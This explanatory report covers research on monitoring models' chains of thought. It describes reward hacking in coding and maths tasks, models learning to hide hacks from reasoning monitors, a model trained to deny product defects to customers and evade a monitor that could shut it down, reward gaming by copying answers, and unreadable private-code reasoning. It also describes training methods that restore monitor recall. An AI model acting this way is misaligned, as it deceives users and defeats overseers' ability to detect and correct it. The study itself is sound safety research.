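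Incentives in the training of older models may also affect a newer model's reasoning, because developers train new models on text from older ones. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models. According to Anthropic, those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood similarly warns that OpenAI's models may inherit hard-to-monitor reasoning from their predecessors, and thinks this could plausibly matter more than the accidental grading itself.

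### Frontier models' control over their reasoning

Weak, accidental training pressure might have little effect on models' reasoning if models are poor at controlling it. In March 2026 the evidence on this looked reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test with more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. Controllability, the share of attempts that follow the instruction, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 reasoning models. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, but still didn't follow it.

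GPT-5.4 Thinking was one of the models whose reasoning graders had seen. It controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters, according to its system card, as cited in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.2%. The accidental grading didn't give GPT-5.4 Thinking general control over its reasoning.

However, a penalty can change a model's reasoning even if the model lacks general control over it, as long as a few rollouts happen to lack what the grader penalizes. The small Qwen models trained on MBPP, for example, didn't have to follow an instruction to stop mentioning hard-coding. OpenAI likewise cautioned that low controllability doesn't guarantee high monitorability, since direct pressure on the reasoning could still make it harder to monitor.

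Within months, newer models had far higher scores. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, quotes OpenAI's figures for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Chains of thought controlled |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the score for GPT-5.4 Thinking, because 10,000 characters is a longer stretch of reasoning and control becomes harder with length. But all three models in the table were measured at the same length, so length doesn't explain the increase among them.

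OpenAI doesn't believe that direct pressure on the reasoning caused it. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with previous models. But in the March study, reinforcement learning on an open 7-billion-parameter model had cut controllability to less than a tenth of its starting value. OpenAI's November study linked reinforcement learning and model-generated data to greater control. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore evidently depends on the model or the kind of training, and the March result may not hold for frontier models.

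Controllability is an imperfect guide to how well monitoring works. The November study also found that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, according to the Russian business publication Инк. But controllability is rising, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider decline in monitorability.

If future models have more control over their reasoning, an accident with the same amount of training pressure could also do more harm. In the example above, one unit of pressure raised the share of rollouts without the admission from 0.1% to 3%. If a model with more control already left the admission out 10% of the time, the same unit would raise the share to 78%. Nobody has measured how often frontier models leave out such admissions before any grader sees their reasoning, and a model with a high controllability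 score may not do so unless asked. But a developer can't assume that an error that had little effect on GPT-5.4 Thinking would have as little effect on a model like Astra.

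## Training that preserves or restores recall

Anwar and colleagues designed a training reward meant to preserve a monitor's recall by keeping the model's reasoning informative while a monitor penalty applies. In an October 2026 follow-up, they used a version of this reward to repair a model that already concealed its hacks, which a developer would otherwise have to discard. Hacking fell sharply in both cases. After the repair, the monitor caught a far larger share of the remaining hacks, but it still missed about half or more.

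### A reward for reasoning that predicts the output

The reward pays a model when its reasoning makes its own output more predictable than other reasoning for the same prompt does. For a rollout with reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$ in a GRPO group of $K = 16$, the researchers calculate how probable the model finds that output after its own reasoning. They compare this with the average probability of the same output after every piece of reasoning in the group:

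$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)$$

The average of $\hat{I}_i$ over many rollouts estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output. Anwar and colleagues also tracked this mutual information in their penalized runs. A hypothetical group of four shows how $\hat{I}_i$ behaves.

| Reasoning | Probability of output after own reasoning | After the other three | Average | $\hat{I}_i$ |
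|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes this output | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Would fit any output | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Points to a different output | 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.10 |

The last row resembles the BigMath rollout that derived 285714 and then submitted −285714.

To get the reward, the researchers divide $\hat{I}_i$ by the number of tokens in the output, multiply it by a constant $a$ and cap the result at $b$, which limits gains but not losses. On MBPP, $a$ was 20 and $b$ was 0.5. For a 40-token program, the reward would be 0.49 for the first row and −0.55 for the last.

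No labels or monitor verdicts enter this calculation, so the reward can't distinguish a hack from honest work. If $Y$ records whether the output is a hack, the total information splits into two parts:

$$I(O; Z \mid X) = I(Y; Z \mid X) + I(O; Z \mid X, Y)$$

A monitor needs the first part, which is what the reasoning reveals about hacking. The second part covers everything else about the output, such as which method a program uses. A model could increase the total through the second part alone, so a high estimate of the total doesn't guarantee that a monitor can find the hacks.

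An openly stated hack can therefore receive as much of this reward as a well-explained honest solution. The monitor penalty makes the combined reward favor honest work. A stated hack loses the monitor reward, and a concealed hack with generic reasoning receives no reward for informativeness. Honest work with informative reasoning can receive both rewards.

### Rewarding the monitor for being right

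For comparison, Anwar and colleagues also tested an oracle reward, which gives +1 when the monitor's verdict matches the ground-truth label and −1 when it doesn't. The total rewards on MBPP show why this intervention is so strong.

| Rollout | Task | Monitor | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success, not flagged | 1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Honest failure, not flagged | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
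| Stated hack, flagged | 1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Unstated hack, not flagged | 1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |

The oracle reward cancels the monitor reward for every hack, so the model gains nothing by concealing one. Even an honest failure earns a higher reward than a hack. The combination effectively penalizes hacking itself, and a developer with the labels it requires could penalize hacks directly.

This may be why the oracle reward did so well here. In the follow-up, Anwar and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDermott and colleagues, which found that rewarding monitor accuracy produced only limited and inconsistent gains.

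### Less hacking under a monitor penalty

The table shows averages over the last 100 training steps. All runs included the task and monitor rewards.

| Task | Additional reward | Hacks | Correct outputs | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | None | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% |
| MBPP | Mutual information | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% |
| MBPP | Oracle | 5.5% | 79.3% | 94.4% |
| BigMath | None | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
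| BigMath | Mutual information | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% |
| BigMath | Oracle | 0.7% | 25.6% | 94.4% |
| Lean 4 | None | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Lean 4 | Mutual information | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% |
| Lean 4 | Oracle | 6.3% | 31.9% | 80.8% |

The mutual-information reward greatly reduced hacking on all three tasks and came close to the oracle reward on two of them. With Gemma on Lean, it cut the final hack rate from 97.6% to 18.4%. Hacking stayed near zero on BigMath with the Llama monitor, where the penalty alone had failed in one of three runs.

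The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence about recall. On MBPP, the monitor was 88.9% accurate, which is consistent with any recall from 7% to 100%. A monitor that never flagged anything would have been 88.1% accurate. On Lean, the monitor was 51.2% accurate, while never flagging anything would have given 74.2%, so it must have flagged at least 31% of non-hacks.

There were still fewer undetected hacks with the mutual-information reward than with the monitor penalty alone. Even if the monitor had missed every hack in the runs with that reward, there would have been about 12 undetected hacks per 100 rollouts on MBPP, 1 on BigMath and 26 on Lean. With the penalty alone, there were at least 43, 90 and 97, respectively.

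On MBPP, the size of the reward can explain much of this. Informative reasoning can earn up to 0.5 more than generic reasoning, which is enough to offset the risk of failure if honest attempts succeed at least half the time, and the model initially solved 69% of the problems. On BigMath, the extra reward was capped at 0.1 and the model initially solved about 7% of the problems, so the reward was far too small to offset that risk. The effect there may have come from the uncapped losses when a model submits an answer that its own reasoning makes unlikely.

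The constants also need careful tuning. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, a low cap didn't reliably prevent hacking, while a high cap led the model to write degenerate outputs that often didn't even work as hacks. The distilled Llama model needed a much larger multiplier because its mutual-information estimates were almost a hundred times smaller. The reward doesn't require labels, but choosing the constants by comparing hack rates would.

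### Repairing a model that already conceals

For the follow-up, Anwar and colleagues started from the MBPP model whose hacks the monitor almost never caught. They trained it for 3,000 steps with a mutual-information reward and no task, monitor or oracle reward. They capped the mutual-information reward at the 75th percentile within each group so that the training pressure fell on the less informative reasoning.

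In one version, they also limited how far the model's outputs could change after a given piece of reasoning. They measured the change with the χ² divergence from the starting model:

$$D = \sum_o \frac{\pi(o \mid x, z)^2}{\pi_{\text{start}}(o \mid x, z)} - 1$$

The target in the main experiment was a divergence of at most 0.4. For a given piece of reasoning, a divergence of 0.4 means the chance of a correct program could rise from 50% to at most about 82%. The limit doesn't restrict which reasoning the model writes.

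The table gives means and standard errors on the same 192 held-out problems used to test the starting model. The last three rows are calculated from the published results.

| | Starting model | Reward only (3 runs) | Reward with output limit (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 86.3% | 10.7 ± 7.5% | 26.6 ± 2.9% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 20.7 ± 12.0% | 48.6 ± 1.6% |
| Recall | 1.4% | 54.5 ± 4.5% | 37.4 ± 7.2% |
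| False-positive rate | 2.9% | 20.1 ± 8.5% | 3.9 ± 0.8% |
| Unflagged hacks per 100 rollouts | 85 | 5 | 17 |
| g-mean² | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Share of flags that are hacks | 75% | 23% | 77% |

Which version is better depends on the measure. Without the output limit, the monitor had higher recall and missed far fewer hacks, but about 69% of outputs were neither hacks nor correct programs, and more than three quarters of the flags were false alarms. With the limit, the model solved more than twice as many problems and most flags were correct. The difference in g-mean² is smaller than its standard error, so it doesn't show which version is better.

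A developer who only wanted to minimize undetected hacks would choose the version without the limit, but one who needed a working coding model or had people check every flag would probably choose the version with it.

Neither version fully repaired the model. In the earlier task-only runs on MBPP, by comparison, recall was at least 92%, and models trained with the correct reward solved 78% of problems. The results also depend on the size of the limit. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 cut the share of correct programs to 30.4% (standard error 12.1 points) because one of the three runs collapsed. The researchers had chosen 0.4 before the held-out evaluation, but based the choice on recall and false-positive rates during training, which require ground-truth labels to measure. All the runs also started from the same damaged model, so the standard errors don't show how well the method would work on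 others.

### Revealing hacks or replacing them

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways a monitor's results can improve. In revelation, the model keeps hacking, but the hack is now explicit in its reasoning. In replacement, the model writes different reasoning and a different, usually honest, program.

Most of the improvement on MBPP came from a drop in hacking. With the output limit, unflagged hacks fell from about 85 to 17 per 100 rollouts. If recall had stayed at 1.4%, the drop in hacking alone would have reduced them to 26. It therefore accounts for about 59 of the 68 fewer unflagged hacks, and better recall accounts for the other 9 or so.

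To find out what had changed in the model, the researchers took reasoning from one version and had the other version write the program.

| Reasoning from | Program from | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 12.0% |
| Starting model | Repaired model | 10.8 ± 1.0% |
| Repaired model | Starting model | 47.6 ± 2.3% |
| Repaired model | Repaired model | 48.2 ± 1.6% |

The starting model wrote correct programs four times as often when given the repaired model's reasoning as when it used its own. Changing which model wrote the program made almost no difference. The starting model could still solve many of these problems, and the training mainly taught it to write reasoning that led to correct programs.

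The model may not need written reasoning on MBPP, but that reasoning can still influence whether it solves a problem or hard-codes the tests.

The repaired models also revealed some of their hacking. The starting model produced only 9 flagged hacks in 768 outputs, while the models repaired with the output limit produced about 74 each. Recall therefore can't have risen only because the hacks that were hardest to detect disappeared. A general increase in flagging can't explain the rise either, since the false-positive rate rose by only one percentage point.

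The reward depends on how much the reasoning helps tell outputs apart, so it doesn't inherently favor replacing hacks with honest solutions. A group in which every rollout has the same honest reasoning and program earns nothing, while a group divided between honest solutions and openly stated hacks can earn more. Anwar and colleagues suggest that their model moved toward honest work because that was easier to reach than openly stated hacking. A model with little ability to solve the task might start stating its hacks instead, which would still help the monitor but leave the developer to deal with the hacking separately.

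### Concealment learned from documents

The method also worked on a model that had learned to conceal its reasoning without a monitor penalty. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels trained models on artificial documents that taught them to hide known product defects from customers of a fictional company. Other documents said that a monitor read the models' reasoning and that detection would lead to shutdown. The documents contained no examples of concealed reasoning. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, undetected deception rose from 3.1% to 50.9% of cases with a defect.

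The model had instructions not to share internal information outside the company. A reader commenting on the study suggests that it may have applied them to reasoning it had learned others would read. The detection rates are consistent with both this explanation and an attempt to deceive the monitor.

Haskins and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-120B on the LeetCode task of Wong and colleagues, with reasoning turned on and penalized when a monitor flagged it. Models given text about the monitor learned to hack undetected about 40% faster than control models. This result supplies one side of the comparison missing from the earlier LeetCode experiments. It also shows that undetected hacking can emerge under a reasoning penalty in a model much larger than those trained on MBPP.

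Anwar and colleagues recreated the defect-hiding model and trained it for 700 steps with the mutual-information reward and the output limit. They tested it on 200 new scenarios, 107 of which involved a defect.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Denied a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5 ± 11.2% |
| Disclosed the defect | 17.3% | 74.6 ± 12.0% |
| Recall on denials | 39.5% | 93.1 ± 1.6% |
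| False-positive rate | 9.4% | 0.8 ± 0.8% |

Undetected denials fell from about 34 to 2 per 100 cases with a defect. The scenarios in which the model still lied might have been easier for the monitor, so the researchers also measured recall on only the scenarios that produced denials both before and after the repair. It rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, much the same as overall.

Honesty improved less consistently than recall. Denials fell to 14.1% by step 500, then rose to 24.5% by step 700, and the final rate varied widely between runs. Without the output limit, the model disclosed every defect, so there were no denials on which to measure recall. Removing the limit reduced correct outputs on MBPP but not on this task, perhaps because answering "yes" truthfully takes less skill than writing a correct program.

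### Copied answers and private codes

A model could try to earn the mutual-information reward by copying its output into its reasoning. On Lean, the full output appeared in 53% of reasoning texts from models trained with that reward, compared with none from models trained with the correct reward. When Anwar and colleagues removed the copied passages and reran the monitor, its accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points on any task, so copying doesn't explain the results. Many of the Lean copies were drafts that the model wrote partway through its reasoning and sometimes corrected. Copying wouldn't necessarily make a monitor worse, because a hard-coded program in the reasoning would be direct evidence of the hack.

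The researchers then tested whether a model would exploit the reward if it knew how the reward worked. They trained GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps on difficult science questions, using one prompt that described the reward in general terms and another that explained the estimator and how to exploit it.

| Prompt | Mutual-information estimate | Answer copied at least twice | Explicit attempts to exploit the reward |
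|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| General description | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Detailed explanation | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% |

Anwar and colleagues consider the differences in the estimate too small to matter. Repeating an answer has limited value, because the reward also depends on how predictable that answer is after the group's other reasoning. If all the rollouts reach the same answer, repeating it adds no reward. But the prompts changed the model's behavior, and the estimate was about a quarter higher with the general description than with the ordinary prompt. The published results give no standard errors, so the increase could be chance or a small gain from exploitation. A longer run might make the difference clearer.

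Private codes are a more serious problem. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model can interpret scores as well as plain English. The equation task encouraged such reasoning because it rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for solving problems while its monitor predicted failure. With the mutual-information reward added, the model stopped misleading the monitor and wrote clear reasoning in one of five runs. In three others, its reasoning included mistakes that it ignored when it answered. In the fifth, the monitor couldn't follow the reasoning, and the mutual-information estimate was the highest of any run, although accuracy on the equations collapsed.

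That task is deliberately extreme, but it shows that the estimate can rise even when the reasoning becomes completely unreadable. Anwar and colleagues suggest that calculating the reward with another model's probabilities could discourage private codes, but they didn't test this.

The output limit in the follow-up offers some protection because it discourages the model from changing what its existing reasoning means. In the MBPP repair, exchanging reasoning between models revealed little sign of such a change. But the limit is measured relative to the model's starting point, so if the damaged model already used a private code, the limit would tend to preserve that code's meaning.

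### Larger models and renewed pressure

The largest model in these repair experiments, GPT-OSS-120B, is well below the frontier. Anwar and colleagues also trained two smaller open models on the same documents, but neither provided another test of the document-based repair. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to deceive but not to conceal its reasoning, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't learn to deceive.

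Frontier models may respond differently because some have much more control over their reasoning. Across the eight models Haskins and colleagues tested, greater control correlated strongly with a larger drop in detection after training on documents about monitoring ($r = 0.80$). A repair method that increased this control could make later concealment easier. Anwar and colleagues checked for such an increase in a version of GPT-OSS-120B they had trained to shorten its reasoning. It followed 9.1% of instructions about its reasoning before the repair and 8.2 to 9.3% afterwards, so there was no clear change. They didn't report the same check for the models that had learned to conceal hacks or defects.

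It also isn't known how long the repair lasts. The researchers measured recall immediately after training and didn't put the repaired models back under a monitor penalty. On MBPP, about 17% of the outputs from the version with the output limit were still unflagged hacks, which training under a renewed penalty could reinforce. Keeping the mutual-information reward during further training might prevent this, as it did in the original runs, but nobody has tested that on a repaired model.
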